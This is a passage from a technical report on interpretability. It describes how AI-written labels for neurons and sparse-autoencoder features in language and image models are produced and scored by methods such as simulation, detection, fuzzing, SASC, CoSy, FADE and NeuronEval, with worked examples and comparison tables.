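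To measure the improvement, Han and colleagues had a model write new sentences from each label and counted how many activated the feature to at least half of its highest known level. Averaged over 12 layers in three models, the share was 59% for the agent's labels and 30% for labels that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass. The gain was much smaller when a model predicted activations on existing text, where the average correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.71. A larger gain on the first test is expected, because the agent refines its labels by writing texts from them, which is almost the same task. The comparison covered only ten features per layer.

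If a label is tested only on texts that should activate the feature, the test may not reveal that the label is too broad. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores each label on seven measures and revises the label to address its weakest scores. One feature's first label was about expressions of knowledge in technical troubleshooting. All four revised labels described the feature as activating on informal French, which the first label had missed, and all four ranked above it. When labels with different meanings score about equally well, the agent reports that the feature is polysemantic.

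The overall figures are less convincing than this example. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o-mini was the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent could write up to four revisions, which were ranked alongside only one original label. With four revisions, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time.

Agents can also start from a concept and look for a feature that matches it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, a test published in September 2026, an agent gets a description of a concept and can submit up to 64 texts at a time to see which features activate on them. It must then name the feature that fits the concept best. *From Input to Output*, published the same month, describes another agent, which can test a feature on every token in the model's vocabulary and also examines how the feature affects the model's output.

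### Putting a feature's vector into words

All the methods so far need texts and activations. But an SAE feature also has a direction, the vector **d** that it contributes when the SAE rebuilds a layer's activations. If a language model can use such vectors in its processing, it may also be able to describe them. The simplest approach is to insert the vector into the model at the position of a placeholder word and ask what the word means. SelfIE (2024) does this without any training.

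Training a language model to write labels helps considerably. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models to produce Neuronpedia's labels for features in Llama 3.1 8B from the features' vectors. A judge model then rated, from 0 to 1, how closely the labels for features held back from training matched Neuronpedia's. The average was 0.76 for a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for SelfIE. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 0.59, so the fine-tuned model had learned to do more than reuse labels from its training data.

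Li and colleagues argue that a model can explain itself better than other models can. The model they studied scored 0.77 when explaining its own features, while Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, scored 0.64. The larger model's vectors have a different length, so it needed a learned mapping between the two models' vectors, and its score rose to 0.74 when the researchers trained that mapping beforehand. The older Llama 3 8B also scored 0.77. The score seems to depend on how well the two models' internal vectors match.

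Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, use a similar design. Their prompt is the same for every feature. At one layer, they add the feature's direction to the model's vectors at several positions in the prompt:

**h**′ = **h** + α n **d** / ‖**d**‖

Here **h** is the model's own vector at a position and n is the average length of these vectors. Dividing **d** by its length ‖**d**‖ and multiplying by n puts every feature on the same scale, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The layers up to this point stay fixed so that **d** keeps its meaning, while the later layers learn to turn the altered vectors into a label.

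Meng and colleagues trained on up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels, after a language model had filtered out vague or badly supported ones. They tested the result on 1,000 other features that had passed the same filter, measuring how often a judge model rated the new label as agreeing with Neuronpedia's. For Gemma 3 27B, agreement was 1.6% before training, 36% after training on 1,500 labels and 52% with all 48,000. Agreement was lower for smaller models and for later layers. At layer 53 it was 27%, with half as many training labels.

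The trained model can label features from a new SAE at the same layer without further training, and agreement was 64% on one such SAE. For features from another model, Meng and colleagues used ordinary text to fit a linear map between the two models' vectors. The 27B model then labelled the 1B model's features about as well as a 1B model trained for the task, at 18% each.

Agreement with Neuronpedia is an imperfect target because its labels come from the strongest examples, and a better label might count as a failure. For a feature whose most strongly activating token is always "forever", Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever". The model can also learn to reproduce Neuronpedia's mistakes. There is some evidence that the model does more than reproduce stock phrases. When Meng and colleagues added the direction for river names to the direction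 for overflowing, it wrote "river overflow".

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to correct such mistakes. Its model also starts by learning Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes several labels for each new feature, and another model writes texts to fit each label. The label whose texts produce the highest activation becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible label with a clearly lower activation becomes the rejected one. Two rounds of training on these pairs make the model more likely to write labels like the preferred ones. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development or programming instructions, while the trained model labelled it as the programming language Dart. A text written from Neuronpedia's label did not activate the feature, while one written from the new label produced an activation of 136, above the recorded maximum of 81.

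This reward depends only on the highest activation among the texts, so a label that names one strong trigger can score highest even if it omits all the others.

### Which explainers are in use in late 2026

Showing a language model the strongest examples is still common. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes this as the classical pipeline and agents as a newer development. Neuronpedia's default labels for the SAEs that He and colleagues studied come from GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive model, but the platform also has labels from stronger models. Transluce offers its fine-tuned explainers for download, including some that work from a feature's vector.

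He and colleagues compared several explainers. They had a model write texts from each explainer's labels and measured how often the texts activated the feature. The table gives averages over the six layers they tested, two in each of three models. Activation Oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| Explainer | Works from | Success rate of texts |
|---|---|---|
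| Activation Oracles | vector | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | examples | 27% |
| GPT-5 | examples | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | examples | 43% |
| SAEExplainer | vector | 49% |

A stronger explainer clearly helped here. SAEExplainer had the highest success rate in all six layers, although its training rewarded it for a similar task. Paulo and colleagues found smaller differences when a model only had to tell snippets that activate a feature from those that don't. Median accuracy was 70% with labels from Llama 3.1 8B, 74% with Llama 3.1 70B and 75% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A vague label may be enough to recognise a feature's snippets among random text, but writing a text that activates the feature requires a more exact label.

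Labels depend on the prompt as well as the model. When Neuronpedia applied its existing explainers to a model trained only on Python, they gave labels such as "snippets of code", which is true of everything that model processes. A new prompt written for Python produced more specific labels. Neuronpedia also has a prompt with few instructions, which it recommends for more capable models.

Even capable explainer models can label the same feature differently. Neuronpedia lists two labels for one feature of Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "databases and data collection". OpenAI's o4-mini, with a different prompt, wrote that the feature activates on sentences that list the contents of a resource, with verbs such as "includes" and "contains". The first label describes a topic and the second describes a kind of sentence, so they lead to different predictions about whether the feature activates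 on a sentence that lists the contents of a suitcase.

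## How is a label scored on its predictions?

When two labels for a unit lead to different predictions, researchers can record the unit's activations and see which predictions are closer. For thousands of units, they usually use another model, the scorer, to make the predictions from the label and some inputs, without access to the activations. Scoring methods differ mainly in what the scorer predicts and on which inputs.

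### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 to score its labels for GPT-2. The scorer, called a simulator, reads the label and a passage and predicts the unit's activation on every token, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations, p, and the real ones, a:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

The sums run over all tokens, and ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 is perfect, and useless predictions score about 0.

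Suppose the flood unit U has the activations below on an eight-token sentence, and a simulator makes predictions from two labels.

| Token | Real | Predicted from "rivers in flood" | Predicted from "bad weather" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| flooded | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| village | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| after | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| heavy | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| rain | 2 | 1 | 7 |

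Every column has an average of 2. For "rivers in flood", the numerator is 66, and the squared deviations add up to 56 for the real activations and 86 for the predictions. The score is 66 ÷ √(56 × 86), or 0.95. For "bad weather", the score is 30 ÷ √(56 × 62), or 0.51. The worse label still does fairly well because its prediction for "flooded" is roughly right, and that token has by far the highest activation.

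The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so their scale does not have to match that of the unit's activations. If the simulator doubled all its numbers, the score would stay the same. In practice, the test covers several passages, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's code pools all their tokens into a single correlation.

The score also depends on the simulator. According to Bau Lab, OpenAI found that larger models were better simulators but not as good as people. A poor score can therefore mean that the simulator predicted badly from a good label. Oikarinen and Weng's simulator for image models was SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.

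### Why scorers see the strongest examples

Most units are inactive on most text, which makes it hard to choose passages for simulation. U activates on 0.5% of passages, so a random sample of five has a 2.5% chance of including at least one that activates it. If U is inactive on all five, every real activation is zero and the correlation is undefined.

OpenAI used top-and-random sampling, which combines five of the passages that activate the unit most strongly with five random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the same mixture for SAE features. As in OpenAI's method, GPT-4 wrote each label from five of the feature's strongest fragments. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other strong fragments and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. The score was the correlation between simulated and actual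 activations over all 640 tokens. The random fragments had to contain some variation in activation.

The labels for the first five features in one of their SAEs show the range of scores. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no label.

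Half of the fragments in such a test come from the very top of the activation range, so the sample is very different from ordinary text. Cunningham and colleagues say that random fragments would be preferable if the sample were large enough. When they used only random fragments, scores were much lower, but SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives they tested, especially in early layers.

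According to Bau Lab, OpenAI had another reason for including the strongest examples in the mixture. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple label that fits all its activations, and the strongest examples let researchers test whether the method would work if that problem were already solved.

### Low scores, and directions that score higher

Only about one in 300 of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons reached a simulation score of 0.8. Chen sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's data and found an average score of 0.16, even with top-and-random sampling. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models.

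The labels or the simulator could be at fault, but so could the neurons. OpenAI tested this possibility by looking for directions that are easier to label. Bau Lab describes the procedure, which starts from a random direction in a layer:

1. Have the explainer write a label for the direction, and have the simulator predict activations from it.
2. Keep those predictions fixed and adjust the direction's weights so that its real activations correlate better with them.
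3. Write a new label for the adjusted direction, and repeat.

The second step is possible because, with the predictions fixed, the correlation changes smoothly with the weights, so the program can calculate which adjustment will raise it. In layer 10, the directions averaged a top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5% of the neurons OpenAI had labelled scored below 0.718.

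The same explainer and simulator can therefore produce much higher scores when the units suit them. But the procedure changes the unit to fit the label, so a high score is partly a result of the procedure and doesn't show that the model uses these directions.

### Detection, fuzzing and embeddings

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, and Paulo and colleagues argue that it is mostly unnecessary for SAE features. A feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so correctly predicting where it is active captures most of its variation.

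The simplest such test is detection. The scorer receives a label and five snippets in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each, depending on whether the snippet fits the label. Paulo and colleagues use 100 snippets that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating snippets accepted + share of other snippets rejected)

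If the scorer applies the label "rivers in flood" for U perfectly, it accepts 38 of the 50 activating passages (76%) and rejects all but two of the other 9,950 (almost 100%), so the balanced accuracy is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5. When Paulo and colleagues gave their scorer labels that belonged to other features, the median balanced accuracy was 0.51.

Fuzzing, unlike detection, requires the scorer to know which token activates the feature. Some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scorer judges whether they match the label. For U, a scorer should accept the example sentence if "flooded" is marked and reject it if "after heavy" is marked.

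"Fuzzing" refers to somewhat different tests. Neuronpedia makes its wrong examples by marking random tokens in texts where the feature is inactive. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes fuzzing as a judgement about tokens within activating texts, which should be harder because the topic doesn't help. It also reports AUROC instead of balanced accuracy. Fuzzing scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

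Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and every snippet into vectors, as a search engine might do with a query and a set of documents, so it doesn't need a scorer that can answer questions. The score is the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen activating snippet is closer to the label than a randomly chosen inactive one.

Paulo and colleagues compared these methods on 800 labels for features of Gemma 2 9B. They also had people rate how well 81 labels described texts that activated the features. The table gives each method's cost with 100 snippets per feature, and the rank correlation of its scores with simulation scores and with the human ratings. The costs assume Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, except for embedding.

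| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 105,000 or 497,000 | $3,600 or $18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

There are two ways to run a simulation, and they differ in cost. In the cheaper one, the simulator processes the whole passage at once, and a program reads the predictions from the probabilities the simulator assigns to each possible number. Companies that sell access to the strongest models often don't reveal these probabilities, which is why Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. In the other, the simulator writes out its predictions token by token, which would cost $219,100 per 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared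 with $6,200 for fuzzing.

In this comparison, fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, though it takes less compute than simulation. That may be partly because the human raters were doing a similar task, since their highest rating was for labels that describe the activation of the tokens. Fuzzing and detection also depend less than simulation on which model does the scoring. For the same labels, the median simulation score was 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 with both models, and the median detection score was 0.74 with Llama and 0.72 with Claude.

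Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one scoring method, because cases where the scores differ can show what is wrong with a label. For example, one feature's label described verbs that connect a subject to further details, often in formal or descriptive language. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it described the tokens well enough but the context badly. The scorer matched "is needed" to the label when those words were marked, but so many sentences contain a linking verb that it could not identify which of them would activate the feature.

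Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. It is easy to see whether the marked text is a link, but a simulator also has to predict *which parts* of the link activate the feature, and the label doesn't include that information.

A third label, about words that connect clauses or indicate movement, scored 0.74 on embeddings and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating sentences mentioned movement, so their vectors were close to the label's. But in a sentence containing "three months to close down", the simulator predicted activation on "waited" and the wrong "to".

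None of the tests that use less compute checks whether a label predicts how *strongly* a feature activates. Their inactive snippets are also usually chosen at random, so a label may lose few points for being too broad (see the next section).

### Inputs written from the label

The methods described so far use existing text, which may contain few examples of a rare concept. A model can instead write new inputs that fit the label, and researchers can record whether those inputs activate the unit.

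Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, do this in a method called Summarize and Score (SASC). GPT-3 sees 30 three-word phrases drawn from the 50 that activate a unit most, and suggests five labels. For each label it then writes 20 sentences, half of them related to the label. The score is

(average activation on related sentences − average activation on unrelated sentences) ÷ σ

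where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's activation on ordinary text. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.3 and σ is 0.5, the label scores 1.8 standard deviations. The program keeps the label with the highest score.

To test whether this picks the right label, Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial units. Each one compares a text with a hidden phrase, such as "related to math", and gives a higher value the closer they are in meaning. SASC recovered 88% of the hidden phrases, compared with 75% without the scoring step. Labels with higher scores were also more often correct. Accuracy fell to 67% when the three-word phrases came from an unrelated collection of texts, and to 68% when the researchers added noise to the activations. Bau Lab cautions that even the unrelated collection belonged to the same group of datasets as the hidden phrases, which may have made the task easier.

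For units in BERT, an older language model, SASC's labels scored 1.6 standard deviations on average, and labels written by people scored 1.0. The comparison favours SASC because it chose its labels using the same score.

Scores in standard deviations are hard to compare between units, because σ depends on how often a unit is on. If a unit is always either off or on at full strength, and is on for half of all texts, σ is half its full activation and a perfect label scores 2. If the unit is on for only 0.5% of texts, as U is, σ is about 7% of full activation and a perfect label scores about 14. The score is safer for choosing between labels for the same unit.

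*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to image models. It uses an image generator to make pictures from the label, typically 50, and compares the unit's activations on these with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the AUROC for generated pictures against control pictures. The other, which is almost the same as SASC's score, is the difference between the two average activations divided by the standard deviation on the control set.

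Kopf and colleagues checked the method on the output units of four networks. Correct class names had an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names had an average between 0.44 and 0.49. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class.

Kopf and colleagues then compared labelling methods on units in the second-to-last layer of six networks. The average AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.96 for INVERT and between 0.78 and 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect. INVERT may have had an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUROC, though on real images rather than generated ones. MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, scored between 0.44 and 0.65, which is close to guessing. Some of its labels were "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". Such labels are hard to draw with an image generator, so a low score may reflect the generator's limits as well as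 the label's. They argue that people should be able to understand a label, and that one too abstract to draw may not be a good description.

A narrow label can score well if it is tested only on pictures made from it and never on pictures that suit a rival label. The tests of MAIA, the image-model agent, partly avoid this. Bau Lab explains that each unit had three labels, written by MAIA, MILAN and a person. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated pictures, for a total of 42 prompts. Another copy of GPT-4 then used each label to pick, from all 42, the seven prompts that should activate the unit most and the seven that should activate it least. If the label is good, pictures made from the first seven should activate the unit strongly and pictures made from the other seven should activate it weakly.

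### Ratings by people and models

A person can also judge whether a label fits. Bau Lab reports that when OpenAI asked people to compare labels, people preferred those with higher simulation scores. OpenAI did this to check that the labels were not helping the simulator in some way that people could not understand.

Most human studies show raters only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. These ratings can show whether the concept is present when the unit is highly active (recall), but not whether the unit activates whenever the concept is present (precision). In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) criticise existing studies for this and for being noisy and costly. Their design covers more of the activation range, with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. Even with methods for reducing the cost, they budget about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and label,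 and expect an error of 20–25% in the estimated correlation. At that price, scoring one label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000.

A language model can do the rating more cheaply if it has a rubric, a fixed scale with a description of each point. Anthropic's researchers used one to measure the specificity of Claude's features in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The rater sees a label and a text and judges how strongly the text expresses the concept, and the researchers compare the ratings with the feature's activations. For their human study, Paulo and colleagues wrote a similar scale with four points:

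1. The label is not related to the text.
2. It is vaguely related.
3. It is incomplete, but what it describes is present.
4. It describes the activation of the tokens.

Some rubrics do not measure how well a label predicts. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o looks at a feature's strongest examples, describes the feature, classifies what triggers it and gives a score, all in one step. The SAE's interpretability score is the average over 100 random features. Because GPT-4o has already seen the examples when it writes the description, the score shows how clear a pattern those examples seem to have and does not test the description on new ones.

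### Four measures in FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine several of these tests, on the view that a single score can't show *why* a label fits badly. They measure four things:

- **Clarity:** whether texts written from the label activate the unit more than random natural texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** whether natural texts that express the concept activate the unit more than those that don't.
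- **Purity:** whether the unit's strongest activations are all on texts that express the concept.
- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept (a later section covers such experiments).

To measure responsiveness and purity, GPT-4o-mini rates natural texts from the top and lower parts of the activation range as 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly expressed and 2 if it is clear. The researchers discard every text rated 1, so the test leaves out borderline cases. Discarding them is sensible because GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger GPT-4o on only 45% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 1, compared with 93% of those it rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2.

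Clarity and responsiveness each equal |2 × AUROC − 1|, so an AUROC of 0.5 becomes 0, and an AUROC of either 0.9 or 0.1 becomes 0.8. Puri and colleagues use the absolute value to include neurons that represent a concept with negative activations, so a high score alone doesn't show whether the unit's activation rises or falls with the concept.

Purity is average precision. "Precision" here treats the feature as a detector of the concept, so it corresponds to what this report calls recall. The texts are ranked from highest activation to lowest. For each text that expresses the concept, the calculation takes the share of texts up to and including that one that express it. Purity is the average of these shares. If the concept is present in the first, second and fourth of five texts, the shares are 1, 1 and ¾, and purity is 0.92. If it is present only in the last three, purity is 0.48.

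Comparing the scores can help identify a problem with the label or the unit. One SAE feature activated on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural texts that activated the feature contained the word "belt". Clarity was low because a model that writes sentences about belts will mostly write about clothing. Another feature, which activated on "each" but also on many unrelated words, had low clarity and purity. When a label captures a unit's main concept and only purity is low, the unit is probably polysemantic.

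Puri and colleagues applied these measures to the labels that Transluce's explainer had written for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores scored only slightly above average on clarity and responsiveness, and below average on purity. Transluce had selected those labels by simulation, mostly on the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, which would rarely include a weaker, unrelated trigger.

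They also compared two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000. Neuronpedia's labels scored lower on the larger SAE, with average clarity falling from 0.43 to 0.29, responsiveness from 0.67 to 0.64 and purity from 0.60 to 0.56. Labels from the researchers' own prompts scored higher on both SAEs and fell in the same way. The researchers suspect that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, so an approximate label is less likely to be good enough. The larger drop in clarity fits this explanation, because clarity depends most on a label's exact wording.

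### The methods compared

| Method | What is predicted | Inputs | Meaning of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | activation on each token | usually five of the strongest passages and five random ones | 1: predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations |
| Detection | whether a snippet activates the unit | activating and inactive snippets | 1: the scorer is right about every snippet |
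| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens are the right ones | snippets with correct or incorrect marks | 1: the scorer is right about every set of marks |
| Embedding | which snippets are closer to the label | activating and inactive snippets | 1: every activating snippet is closer than every inactive one |
| SASC | higher activation on related sentences | sentences written by a model | no maximum; depends on how rarely the unit activates |
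| CoSy (AUROC) | higher activation on generated pictures | generated pictures and control photographs | 1: every generated picture activates the unit more than every control |
| Rubric | how well the label fits a text | usually texts that activate the unit | top rating: the rater thinks the label fits every text shown |
| FADE: clarity | different activation on texts written from the label | generated texts and random natural ones | 1: activations on the two groups don't overlap |
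| FADE: responsiveness | different activation where the concept is present | natural texts rated 0 or 2 | 1: activations on the two groups don't overlap |
| FADE: purity | the concept is present at the highest activations | natural texts rated 0 or 2 | 1: every text with the concept ranks above every text without it |

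## Which scores catch a label that is too broad or too narrow?

Many of these scores hardly change when a label is far too broad, and others hardly change when it is far too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues worked out which scores have which weakness by writing 18 of them in the same form, a framework they call NeuronEval. Each score compares two lists with one entry per input, the unit's activations, f(x), and the probabilities that the concept is present, c(x). If two scores use the same lists, any disagreement between them must come from their formulas.

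### The pet neuron

The simplest example is an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets. Suppose the dataset has six images: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on three of them, the two dogs and the cat.

| Label | Images with the concept | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
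| pet | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", and precision is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for any other label. A person who looked only at the images that activate the neuron, as most human raters do, would have no reason to reject "animal", since all three images show animals.

IoU also ranks the labels for the flood unit U sensibly. It is 0.10 for "water", 0.44 for "rivers", 0.73 for "rivers in flood" and 0.89 for "rivers in flood, or knitting patterns". However, "the Danube in flood" also has an IoU of 0.10, although it is much too narrow and "water" is much too broad. A researcher therefore needs separate precision and recall scores to correct a bad label.

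Many papers combine the two into the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank labels in the same order. The label "rivers in flood" has an F1 of 0.84.

### Removing and adding positives

Few real units have a known concept with obvious broader and narrower alternatives. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore take a unit's correct label, or the best one available, and randomly change which inputs are marked as containing that concept. In the missing labels test, they mark each input that contains the concept as not containing it with probability ½. In the extra labels test, they mark randomly chosen inputs that lack the concept as containing it, until the number of positives has roughly doubled.

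The damaged label is worse in both cases, so a reliable score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a score as falling if it dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed it if it fell for more than 90% of units in every test. They used real units from eight setups, including image classifiers, a linear probe for features of birds, and the output layers of two GPT-2 models. They also simulated units whose activations match a concept exactly. The table shows how often some of the scores fell for the real units.

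| Score | Example of use | Falls when half the positives are removed | Falls when the positives are doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | human ratings of the strongest examples | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | detection | 99% | 54% |
| AUROC, with inputs ranked by the label's predictions | embedding scoring | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | OpenAI's simulation | 88% | 60% |
| Precision | texts written from a label | 46% | 100% |
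| AUROC, with inputs ranked by activation | INVERT, CoSy | 53% | 100% |
| Difference in average activation | SASC, CoSy | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | – | 24% | 70% |
| IoU | Network Dissection | 94% | 100% |
| F1 | Huang and colleagues' test | 94% | 100% |
| AUPRC | – | 96% | 99% |
| Cosine similarity | – | 99% | 99% |
| Correlation, all inputs | labels made of weighted concepts | 99% | 100% |

Only the last five scores pass. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is the label's precision averaged over all possible cut-offs for predicting that the unit is active. The results were similar on the simulated units. Doubling the positives never lowered recall and lowered the top-and-random correlation only 44% of the time.

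The popular automatic methods for language models, such as simulation, detection and embedding scoring, are therefore too lenient on broad labels. Methods that generate new inputs from a label are too lenient on narrow ones. Suppose a model writes 20 passages about floods, and a researcher compares them with 1,000 ordinary passages. Some of the ordinary passages may also be about floods, but the researcher counts them all as negatives. The researcher therefore needs a score that tolerates missing positives, but such a score can't penalise a narrow label for leaving them out.

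A random set of extra positives isn't much like a real concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real categories. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the next broader category from WordNet, a database of word meanings. IoU fell for 99.8% of the units. The top-and-random correlation fell for 70%, compared with 47% when the extra positives were random. Some scores that failed the random test therefore catch more of the realistic errors, but they still miss many.

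### Why rare activations cause the failures

Suppose a unit activates on 10 of 10,000 inputs. The table compares a perfect label, a label that also covers 10 other inputs, and a label that covers only five of the 10.

| Score | Perfect label | Twice too broad | Half missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
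| AUROC, with inputs ranked by activation | 1 | 0.75 | over 0.999 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The broad label is wrong about half of the inputs it covers, yet its accuracy is 0.999, because accuracy counts the 9,980 inputs on which the label correctly predicts that the unit is inactive. Balanced accuracy is also high, even though it gives the active and inactive inputs equal weight, because all 10 mistakes are among the 9,990 inactive inputs and make up only 0.1% of them. IoU and F1 exclude the 9,980 correctly predicted inactive inputs, so these can't hide the mistakes.

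Suppose a unit activates on a share p of all inputs, and its label matches those inputs exactly. Broadening the label to cover twice as many inputs, including all the original ones, lowers accuracy by p and balanced accuracy by p / (2(1 − p)). With p = 0.4, the drops are 0.40 and 0.33, which are easy to see. With p = 0.001, they are only 0.001 and 0.0005. IoU falls by 0.50 in both cases.

Researchers estimate scores from a sample of inputs, using a scorer that makes mistakes, so they may miss a tiny drop that would identify the better label if measured exactly. Suppose a detection test for the unit above includes 100 random inactive inputs. There is only about a 10% chance that any of them is among the 10 that the broad label wrongly covers. If one is, and the scorer gets everything else right, balanced accuracy falls by 0.005.

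Rarity also explains why top-and-random sampling is weak. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones. For simulated units that activated on about half of all inputs, doubling the number of inputs a label marked as positive always lowered its score. The score fell 93% of the time for units that activated on 10% of inputs, but only 23% of the time for those that activated on 1%, and 3% of the time for those that activated on 0.1%.

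The real units fit this pattern. When the positives doubled, the top-and-random correlation fell for about 94% of the units for bird features, such as wing colour, which each appear in at least 5% of the images. It fell for 45% of the output units of an ImageNet classifier, most of whose classes appear in only 0.1% of the images. The problem is especially serious for SAE features, most of which are rarely active.

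### Units with a known function

A score can pass both tests and still be poor at picking the right label from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on units with a known function, such as a classifier's output unit for "goldfish". They scored every pair of unit and label and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one.

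Averaged over ten setups, correlation scored 0.877, cosine similarity 0.867, AUPRC 0.841, and IoU and F1 both 0.814. Precision scored 0.804, almost as high as IoU, although it had failed the missing labels test. Recall scored 0.672 and top-and-random correlation 0.661.

The results depend heavily on which wrong labels are available. For one ImageNet classifier, the researchers first used only the 1,000 class names and then added 400 broader categories, each with its own unit.

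| Score | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Difference in average activation | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

When the only wrong labels are other classes, such as "teapot" for the goldfish unit, all five scores look perfect. They differ only when the wrong labels include some that are partly right, such as "fish". This weakens some of the evidence in earlier sections for scoring methods. For example, CoSy showed that correct class names score much higher than random ones, but a score can pass that check and still fail to distinguish a class from a broader category.

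Cosine similarity came second in this comparison, but it is sensitive to a unit's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the units for bird features, cosine similarity's result dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores' results stayed the same. The added constant makes every unit look active all the time, so cosine similarity gives higher scores to concepts that are nearly always present. A hidden unit's average activation doesn't matter in itself, because the next layer can cancel it out. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the average before applying the same formula.

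Most of the units in this comparison were output units or units trained to detect a named concept. Hidden units may behave differently, so Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying on the exact ranking. They are more confident in the missing and extra labels tests, because the failures follow from the scores' formulas and do not depend on the kind of unit. Passing those tests is still only a minimum requirement.

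The better scores also need more ratings. Raters can measure recall by looking only at inputs that activate the unit, but for correlation or IoU they have to check every input for the concept, and most inputs don't contain it. One way to reduce the work is to keep oversampling the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, but weight the results to correct the bias. The score is then right on average, but the sample may still have too few random inputs to include any of the label's mistakes. Another way is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, and combine the two.

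### An audit of high-scoring labels

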